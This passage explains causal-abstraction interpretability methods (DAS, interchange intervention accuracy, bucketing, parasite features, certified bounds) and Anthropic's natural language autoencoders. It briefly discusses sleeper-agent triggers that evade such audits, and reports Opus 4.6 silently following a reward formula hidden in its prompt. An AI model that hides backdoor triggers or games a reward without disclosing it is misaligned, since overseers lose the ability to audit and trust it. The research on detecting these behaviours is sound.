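*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first application of this kind to a large general-purpose language model. It studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. It used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave the item's price. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not show which one the model used. The table gives each algorithm's best IIA across the layers and positions they tested, and its approximate score with a random rotation instead of a learned one.

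| Proposed intermediate variable | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| The pair of limits | 72% | 60% |

The two algorithms that check limits did far better than the others, and about as well as Alpaca's own accuracy allowed. The checks seemed to be complete by around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and their results seemed to reach the final position later. Each variable needed 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions.

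A learned rotation has millions of adjustable numbers, so it could fit its training swaps by accident. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the rotation fixed and changed the task. A rotation trained with one pair of limits scored 95 per cent with another pair. Adding irrelevant text before the prompt, or changing the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", lowered the best IIA only from 86 to 83 per cent. When they applied the method to a network with random weights, IIA reached up to 69 per cent, close to the 66 per cent from always giving the most common answer, and dropped to zero in the transfer tests. The transfer tests are therefore better evidence for the limit-checking algorithms than the peak scores.

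DAS has since become a standard tool. In 2026, researchers used it to study how language models compare quantities in different units, choose the right pronoun and do arithmetic on cyclic concepts. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies it to grammar, using one direction per variable. It scores each swap by the change in the odds of the two answers, which detects effects too small to change the model's choice. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) works on giving claims based on such swaps statistical guarantees that remain valid however long testing continues.

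The method can also fail to find a variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) looked for the carried digit in four-digit addition problems in two versions of a model. With the best location and rotation Boundless DAS found, only 1.6 per cent of swaps on new problems produced the predicted answer in one version, and 12.5 per cent in the other. The model may still have a carry variable. Wu and colleagues point out that DAS can miss a variable that the network represents in a highly nonlinear way, and that it can only test algorithms somebody has thought of.

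### When a hypothesis is partly right

Intermediate scores are the hardest to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) built a real version of the adder by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. DAS could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers fitted better than the same hypothesis about any other pair, but it was never fully accurate. The hypothesis that one variable holds the complete sum fitted perfectly at every layer, but it is the same as the black-box summary.

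Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70 per cent means that an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading. They let different algorithms explain different inputs, and report how many inputs have an explanation other than the black box. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, individual algorithms perfectly explained at most about half of the inputs, while some combinations explained 75 or 88 per cent.

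Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, published in May, use the pattern of failures to find out where a hypothesis holds and how to improve it. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task, and keep only inputs that the network answers correctly. A failed swap then counts against the explanation and not the network's ability.
2. Find a candidate location for a high-level variable, using DAS or swaps of whole activations. The method is for locations where the IIA is above chance but well short of perfect.
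3. Swap every pair of inputs in a sample in both directions, and connect two inputs if both swaps give the predicted result. Then look for large groups, or "buckets", in which almost every pair is connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the boundary is probably not an accident of the sample.

In the invented adder, the 970 inputs with x + y of 16 or less would form a perfect bucket, meaning that every swap between them works. The few other inputs would bring the overall IIA down to 94.1 per cent.

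Real networks are noisier, and one failed swap is enough to break up a group in which every pair must be connected. Li and colleagues therefore accept a bucket if at least 98 per cent of its pairs are connected. Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so they use a greedy search. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn. It keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely connected, and stops when any addition would take the group below 98 per cent. It then keeps the largest group, removes it from the sample and starts again. The inputs left at the end form their own bucket.

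### Recovering a formula from its output

For their first test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to decide whether six tokens satisfy the formula

(o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where each o is a comparison between two tokens. For example, o₃ is true if the second and fourth tokens are the same. The model learned only from inputs and answers, so it could equally well have learned to compute "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which always gives the same answer.

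The initial hypothesis included only the final answer. DAS located the answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, and with an IIA of about 78 per cent at an earlier position. Bucketing at the earlier position divided the inputs into a group where "o₁ and o₂" was always false and a group where it was always true.

We should expect this if the earlier position holds only o₃. When "o₁ and o₂" is false for both inputs, the answer is o₃, so swapping o₃ has the same effect as swapping the answer. When "o₁ and o₂" is true for both, the answer is "true" before and after the swap. A swap fails only if the inputs differ on "o₁ and o₂" and o₃ is false for the source. With each comparison true half the time, that happens in 3 of 16 cases, giving an IIA of 81 per cent, close to the measured 78.

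The split suggested that the hypothesis needed another variable, o₄, for "o₁ and o₂". Li and colleagues added it and repeated the procedure. DAS found one location that held o₄ almost perfectly and another, in an earlier layer, that matched it only partly. The buckets at the earlier location differed in o₁, which suggested splitting o₄ into o₁ and o₂. After two rounds, they had recovered the whole formula from its output and had evidence that the model used this version rather than the equivalent one.

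Li and colleagues had considerable help in recovering the hypothesis, although they describe it as recovered from scratch. Someone had to recognise what distinguished the buckets, and they already knew the three comparisons that made up the formula. One of their two classifiers took the truth values of those comparisons as input. They acknowledge that the method is a structured search within a task people have already defined, and that it may struggle when several variables interact.

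### Results on pretrained models

The second task used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name at that position. If so, copying in the activation from a prompt that asks about the second statement should make the model answer with the second name in the base prompt.

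In a sample of 512 prompts, only 24 per cent of pairs passed in both directions. The well-explained bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the other bucket contained mostly questions about the middle six. Researchers had already found this pattern in 2025 by measuring each position separately, but bucketing revealed it without anyone specifying that positions should be compared.

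A classifier that used only the position of the relevant statement picked out a well-explained group with an IIA of 90 per cent. A classifier that used SAE features raised this to 98 per cent. The model's activations therefore contain information, beyond position, about when the hypothesis works. High scores are informative here because most swaps between the four well-explained positions should change the answer.

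In the third task, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about the languages people speak in different cities. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS designed to change a city's language while leaving its country, continent and other attributes alone. Its IIA on new examples was only 14.3 per cent, and only about 10 per cent of pairs passed in both directions. Bucketing put English-speaking cities in one group and Spanish-speaking cities in another, each with an IIA of around 98 per cent. The remaining cities went into a group with a very low IIA. A classifier based on SAE features reproduced this split with 90 per cent accuracy.

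Li and colleagues conclude that the learned directions represent a few large language groups rather than language in general. A simpler possible explanation is that the directions have no effect on language at all. If the base and source cities are both English-speaking, the predicted answer is "English" with or without the swap, so such directions would pass the test. They would fail whenever the two languages differed, which would produce much the same groups. Scoring only the swaps that should change the answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

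## Can a wrong summary pass the tests?

The "language" directions in Llama may have passed tests that swapped between English-speaking cities only because those swaps were not supposed to change the answer. A wrong summary can also pass swaps that should change the answer. The alignment map may supply the answer itself, another explanation may fit just as well, the swaps may miss the part of the network that matters, or the score may be partly due to chance.

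### A map that fits anything

DAS searches for a rotation of the activation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows other alignment maps, including non-linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can take any form, some map will align almost any network with any algorithm for the same task, with an IIA of 100 per cent.

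The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable, although the third can fail in theory if the last layer is too narrow for the vocabulary.

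The three-digit adder shows roughly how such a map can work. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y and then adds z. Suppose the map rewrites each activation as two codes, each of which identifies the whole input. A swap then combines the first code from (4, 5, 6) with the second code from (1, 2, 3). No real input has this pair of codes, so the map can turn the pair into any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 12. This matches the predicted answer, 4 + 5 + 3, but the sum is built into the map, so the match is not evidence of how the network adds. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual answer, so the network itself has to solve the task.

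A map like this might exist but be impossible to learn, so the researchers also trained invertible neural networks as maps and tested them on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the two names. The maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on Pythia language models of four sizes whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem.

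Flexible maps can also undermine claims about where a network stores a variable. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps found the variables easily in the first layer but much less well in the third, while non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that a linear map can miss variables that the network represents non-linearly, but a map flexible enough to detect them may also detect variables that the network doesn't represent.

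### Can restrictions on the map solve this?

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the IOI task around training step 3,000. The linear map's IIA rose along with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map's IIA was nearly perfect from the start. However, the researchers could not turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the linear map, too, was supplying part of the answer.

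Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When the training and test prompts used different names, the flexible map's IIA was low. The map had done well on unseen prompts in the main experiments, so an ordinary held-out sample would not have exposed the problem. Wu and colleagues' transfer tests on a network with random weights gave a similar result.

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks became common. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, far too many objects count as computers. Geiger and colleagues review these "triviality arguments" and conclude that generalisation and prediction are the most useful way to study which mappings to accept. On this view, a mapping that works only on the names used to fit it is a poor explanation, even if its score is high.

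Researchers can also compare IIA across maps of different complexity. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had a near-perfect IIA throughout training, while the IIA of a four-layer map dipped around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training. A graph of IIA against complexity therefore shows how much the result depends on the map's complexity, but not how much extra accuracy would justify another layer. Researchers never settled the same question about probes, which can also memorise answers if they are flexible enough.

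Even a linear map can give a false result. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

Suppose the activation is h = (gender, number). Gender is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the model writes "are" if the number coordinate is positive and "is" otherwise. (The values are invented.) The base is "The man next to the counter" and the source is "The woman next to the counter", so the activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Swapping the component along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) gives

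h′ = (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The number coordinate is now positive, so the model outputs "are". A researcher could wrongly conclude that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although both subjects are singular and the model never uses gender. The diagonal direction turned a difference in gender into a change in number. Swapping either coordinate alone would leave the output as "is".

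Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and trained models have many of both. They used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found parasite features in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Defenders of DAS answered an earlier, similar objection by pointing out that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a good answer for someone who only wants to steer the model, since the diagonal swap does change the verb, but it doesn't help an auditor who asks whether the model uses gender to choose verbs.

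### When several explanations pass

Even if the map is simple and the network agrees exactly with the algorithm under every intervention, that agreement does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A different algorithm may also pass the tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

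1. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the consistent ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates.
2. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate variables with an IIA of 100 per cent.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The second found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, and both algorithms fitted perfectly.

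The numbers are large partly because a neuron can have several readings. If its value is the number of inputs that are 1, a cut between 0 and 1 makes it an "or" gate, and a cut between 1 and 2 makes it an "and" gate. A reading remains possible if it is consistent with the labels on the neurons before and after it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling after four gates. Nobody can list every explanation for a language model, but in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last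 few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this variety is harmless. If a network keeps two copies of a variable, an explanation that points to either copy is correct but incomplete. Disagreement about which intermediate steps the network takes is more serious. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who needs only prediction or control may not care about it. For people who do care, they doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different account.

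*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards, recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of choosing one arbitrarily. If many explanations fit because the method allows too many kinds, it recommends restricting the kinds accepted. If many fit because the network has several mechanisms that would each be enough, it recommends more varied interventions. Using fewer tests never narrows the set, because every explanation that passes a set of tests also passes any smaller set of those tests.

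### Comparing networks without explaining them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work the same way, without first describing how either one works. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test first makes variants of each network by changing or removing components that do not matter for the task, so each variant should keep its original's interpretation. It then compares how closely the networks' activations match after the best linear transformation. If networks A and B share an interpretation, B should match A about as closely as A's own variants do, so a variant of A should be the closer match only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if a network's own variants are always closer.

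To check the score, they wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, turned them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sort the numbers, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore reflected the broad difference in method as well as differences between individual programs.

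They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them. If this result is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

The test does not solve the problem of many explanations, because whoever makes the variants must already know which components are irrelevant. In the IOI experiment, that information came from the earlier circuit studies. Congruity can show that a description of one network probably applies to another, but not that the description is right. Some pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

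### What a perfect IIA leaves untested

IIA measures only the output, so it won't reveal that another of the algorithm's variables has the wrong value after a swap if the final answer is right. It also doesn't test the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the output copies unit a when unit u is off and is the opposite of a when u is on, but the explanation includes only the copying. If u is off for every test input, every swap at a gives the predicted result and the IIA is 100 per cent. In a sleeper agent, u could be the unit that detects the trigger.

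In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested how well different scores detect such errors. They built ten simulated systems with an agreed high-level explanation, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a transformer compiled from a known program and the 6502 processor used in early home computers. They paired each correct explanation with deliberately broken versions and compared more than thirty scores. Scores based on prediction, information or similarity did not reliably separate good explanations from bad ones. The most reliable scores came from causal abstraction.

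Their own score, the causal abstraction error (CAE), is the average of

D(values the explanation predicts, values the network gives)

where D measures the difference between the two sets of values, which can include intermediate variables as well as the output. Each test sets some of the explanation's variables to random values and gives the network a matching internal state. Some tests also overwrite the omitted parts of the network with noise. If those parts really are irrelevant, the noise should change nothing.

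In six experiments, each designed around a particular kind of error, IIA detected two of the errors. CAE detected four without the noise and all six with it. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough.

If an explanation is wrong for a fraction p of inputs, the number of random tests needed to find an error grows in proportion to 1/p. For a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, it takes about 3 million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

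CAE is also harder than IIA to apply to a language model. IIA only copies activations from real inputs, but CAE needs a way to construct an activation for any chosen value of a variable, which the researchers supplied by hand for their systems. The noise can also push a network into states it never normally enters, and in one experiment this made a correct explanation look worse. Méloux and colleagues say that a contrived map can still pass the test.

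### An audit of 50 networks

Good performance on ordinary inputs is much weaker evidence than any of these interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a puzzle made from three handwritten digits. Digits of 5 or more count as "large" and the rest as "small". The first digit is a pointer. If it is small, it selects the left of the other two digits, and if it is large, it selects the right. The network must classify the selected digit as large or small. In the images available to the auditor, large digits are always red and small digits are always green.

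The networks have one internal unit per digit, which is either on or off. A unit might turn on when the digit's shape indicates "large", when its colour does, only when both do, or when either does. These four possibilities for each of three digits give 64 candidate explanations, all of which make the same predictions about the auditor's images.

All 50 networks scored at least 97.6 per cent on new images of this kind. Those that used only colour scored 100 per cent, yet the intended explanation, based on shape, gave the wrong prediction for 52 per cent of interventions that changed one or two things. More images of the same kind would not have helped, because they never include the combinations that distinguish the explanations, such as a small red digit.

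The audit therefore edits the images. At each step, it chooses the smallest edit for which the remaining candidates make different predictions, such as recolouring the pointer, and eliminates the candidates that predicted the wrong answer. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same prediction for every edit that changes up to two things. This never took more than six edits, the fewest that can guarantee a result with 64 candidates. Whenever the true explanation was among the candidates, the final predictions were correct for every permitted intervention, in all 53,496 runs.

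The procedure can fail if the correct explanation is not among the candidates. In ten of the networks, the pointer's unit accurately encoded the digit's size, but the output did not depend on that unit and used a second, hidden route instead. A probe would have found what the intended explanation predicts. When the audit included swaps of the internal units, every certificate it issued for these networks, covering up to two changes, was wrong. In all 64 candidates, the pointer's unit affected the output, so the candidates did not differ on this point and the audit never tested it. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 93 per cent of the false certificates.

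So an efficient search for the best explanation on a list still needs some tests chosen independently of that list. The audit was also easier than most, because the researchers had built the networks with one unit per digit. For a language model, researchers would first have to learn an alignment map, which could itself be wrong.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 100 tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about five false alarms are expected.

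*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, with random weights. Several measurements of its activations appeared to correlate with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but not every false finding. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, so a probe can do far better than chance even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The probability that the real network scores higher than all of 20 random copies by chance is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained version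 of the network, depending on which alternative explanation they want to exclude.

This comparison would immediately expose the flexible maps that scored 100 per cent on random Pythia models. It would probably be less effective against parasite features. A parasite feature needs a direction that steers the output in a particular way, and training may create that direction, so the feature could score much higher on the trained network than on random ones.

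### Error bounds for a search that changes course

Researchers often report IIA as a single number from a sample of swaps. If they fix the number of swaps n in advance, a standard formula gives the margin of error:

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the margin. With 1,000 swaps and δ = 5 per cent, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. But researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good, and the formula does not allow for that.

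Certified Interventional Fidelity, the method that Asiaee proposes, gives bounds that stay valid however often people look. The simplest version replaces δ in the formula with

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These smaller chances add up to δ over all n, so the chance that the bounds are ever wrong is at most δ. The margin is therefore wider, at 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. To avoid skewing the average, they weight each result by the swap's intended probability divided by the probability with which they chose it. Suppose one type of swap should make up 1 per cent of the tests, but researchers devote 30 per cent of their tests to it and draw the rest as originally planned. This type then makes up 30.7 per cent of the tests, so each of its results gets a weight of about 0.03, while every other result gets a weight of about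 1.43. Drawing a fixed share of the tests as originally planned prevents any weight from becoming very large.

In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler makes a series of bets against each possible value of the true score. If a value is right, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 by betting against it, so the method rejects any value for which this happens. In Asiaee's experiments, this version reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

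The experiments also show that a faithfulness score depends heavily on the choice of swaps, so it means little without a description of them. Asiaee compressed a layer of 512 units in a digit classifier to 256 and swapped each remaining unit with a fixed probability. When that probability was 10 per cent, the best compressed network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. The same network agreed only 69 per cent of the time when the probability was 50 per cent.

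Precise bounds do not identify the right explanation either. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads all restored at least 90 per cent of the model's normal behaviour on average, and certifying this took only 102 to 118 tests per circuit. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen score but does not establish that the score measures the right thing.

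### Which check catches which error

The checks complement one another. Comparison with random weights takes the least work, and it can save researchers from running the other checks on a worthless map.

| Error | Check that can expose it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The map supplies the answer | Repeat the analysis on random networks, and test on new names and wording | A linear map may still join unrelated directions |
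| The map joins two unrelated directions | Find the two directions and swap each separately | Researchers may not know which directions to separate |
| Several explanations fit | Choose interventions on which they disagree | The right explanation may not be on the list |
| Every explanation on the list is wrong | Add random interventions that ignore the list | Rare errors need a very large number of tests |
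| An omitted part matters | Disturb the omitted parts and compare intermediate values | Disturbances may create states the network never enters |
| The score is partly luck | Correct for the number of analyses, and use bounds that allow for repeated looks | The score may measure the wrong thing |

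## How is an activation turned into a written description?

Before the tests in the last section can start, someone has to suggest what a location holds, such as a sum or the order of two names. The tests can mislead if the right suggestion is not on the list. A written description of an activation might supply ideas that nobody had thought of. It is still a summary that replaces thousands of numbers with a few hundred words, and the training of the system that writes it determines which differences between activations it records.

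In May 2026, Anthropic published a method called the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An NLA is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the original activation accurately, so nobody has to label what the activation means.

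### From activation to text and back

Both halves start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to read. The target's weights stay fixed. Most of Anthropic's NLAs use activations from the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the target.

A language model normally begins by replacing each token with a vector called its embedding. The verbalizer's prompt is a fixed instruction to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The researchers scale the activation to a set length and use it in place of the placeholder's embedding. The verbalizer then processes the prompt as usual and writes a few short paragraphs describing it, one token at a time.

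The scaling matters because the early layers normally receive embeddings, which are quite different from activations deep in the network. In the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the inserted vector much longer than a typical embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can use it.

The reconstructor is the target model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ. The map is needed because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, the reconstructor's activation is its state after reading a description, not the state the target was in.

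Both halves train to minimise the squared error

‖h − ĥ‖²

between the activation h and the reconstruction. If both vectors have length 1, this equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so only their directions matter.

A good score can still leave a large error. Suppose, as an invented example, that the activations have length 1 and their average has length 0.6. Their variance is then 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of that variance unexplained, or 0.19, so a typical error is √0.19, about 44 per cent of the activation's length. The swaps that changed Gemma's answers about capitals moved the activation by only 1 to 5 per cent. Much of an NLA's error may lie in directions that later layers ignore, but squared error doesn't distinguish those directions from the ones that later layers use.

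### Training the two halves

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", the list includes the need to complete the name "Joseon". The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the target's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

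Claude writes these summaries without seeing the activation, so they are guesses about what it contains. The next stage drops them and trains on reconstruction alone. Each step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes several different descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one.
2. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the real activations as targets.
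3. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher when the reconstruction error is lower.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because a description is a series of discrete word choices, and the error signal cannot pass back through them. Reinforcement learning instead compares several descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write text like the third and less likely to write text like the first.

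Nothing in the squared error requires readable English. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. A KL penalty helps to prevent this. The verbalizer maximises

reward − β · KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer at the start)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Text that the warm-started verbalizer would almost never have written is therefore costly, even if it helps the reconstructor. In a smaller replication on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set β to 0.01. The penalty keeps the style close to that of Claude's summaries, but it doesn't check whether the content is true.

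Anthropic's trained NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so improvement slows as training continues. Raising the FVE of the NLA for Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe a website where anyone can try the NLAs for this model and for Llama-3.3-70B.

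The score also depends on the kind of text. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B that scored 0.63 on web pages and chats but 0.30 on the model's own mathematical reasoning.

### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on activations that should contain a known fact, such as a user's occupation. They gave the descriptions to a grader model and checked whether it could recover the fact. For NLAs trained on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, performance improved during training across five such tests.

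Some gains were modest. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose only from 83 to 86 per cent, so imitating Claude's summaries had already produced nearly all of its final accuracy. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed. FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs across models, since the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests.

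Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written or an essay writer's native language. Qwen made each guess once from the text and once from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use. The NLA put into words information that Qwen had picked up from the text but did not use when asked directly.

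Some of the information an NLA misses may be at other layers. Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. This NLA was better than the standard version at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected at layer 12, and about as good or better on their other tests.

### Editing a description to change the model

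A description can match an activation without mentioning anything that the target model uses. To test whether the model uses what a description mentions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and steered the model with the difference.

They gave Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model often ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they added the difference Δ to the real activation at the line break:

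h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels many of their shared errors. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may be part of the problem.

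The word "mouse" appeared in the edited text, so the vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a reward formula that favoured even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, and averaged the resulting differences. Adding this average at that one token made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so the vector seems to have changed something the model uses to choose between odd and even. But small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even answers, and the experiment apparently cannot be repeated through Opus's public interface.

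Both experiments show that the reconstructor can translate a change in wording into a direction that the target uses. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the activation correctly, because a pair of hand-written sentences might have produced a similar direction. In a larger test of the same idea, Vitenko found 35 points in one of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to a mathematics problem where the model was about to express doubt about its work. At each point, Vitenko replaced the end of the NLA's description, which predicted the next words, with a prediction that the solution would continue. Vitenko averaged the resulting differences into a single direction and added it at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems. On a test of school mathematics, the model wrote 45.8 per cent fewer tokens and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. On competition problems it lost 3 to 7 points,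 because the direction suppressed useful checks along with useless ones. Vitenko acknowledges not having tested whether hand-written text would have worked as well without the NLA's descriptions.

### Why did Claude answer in Russian?

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

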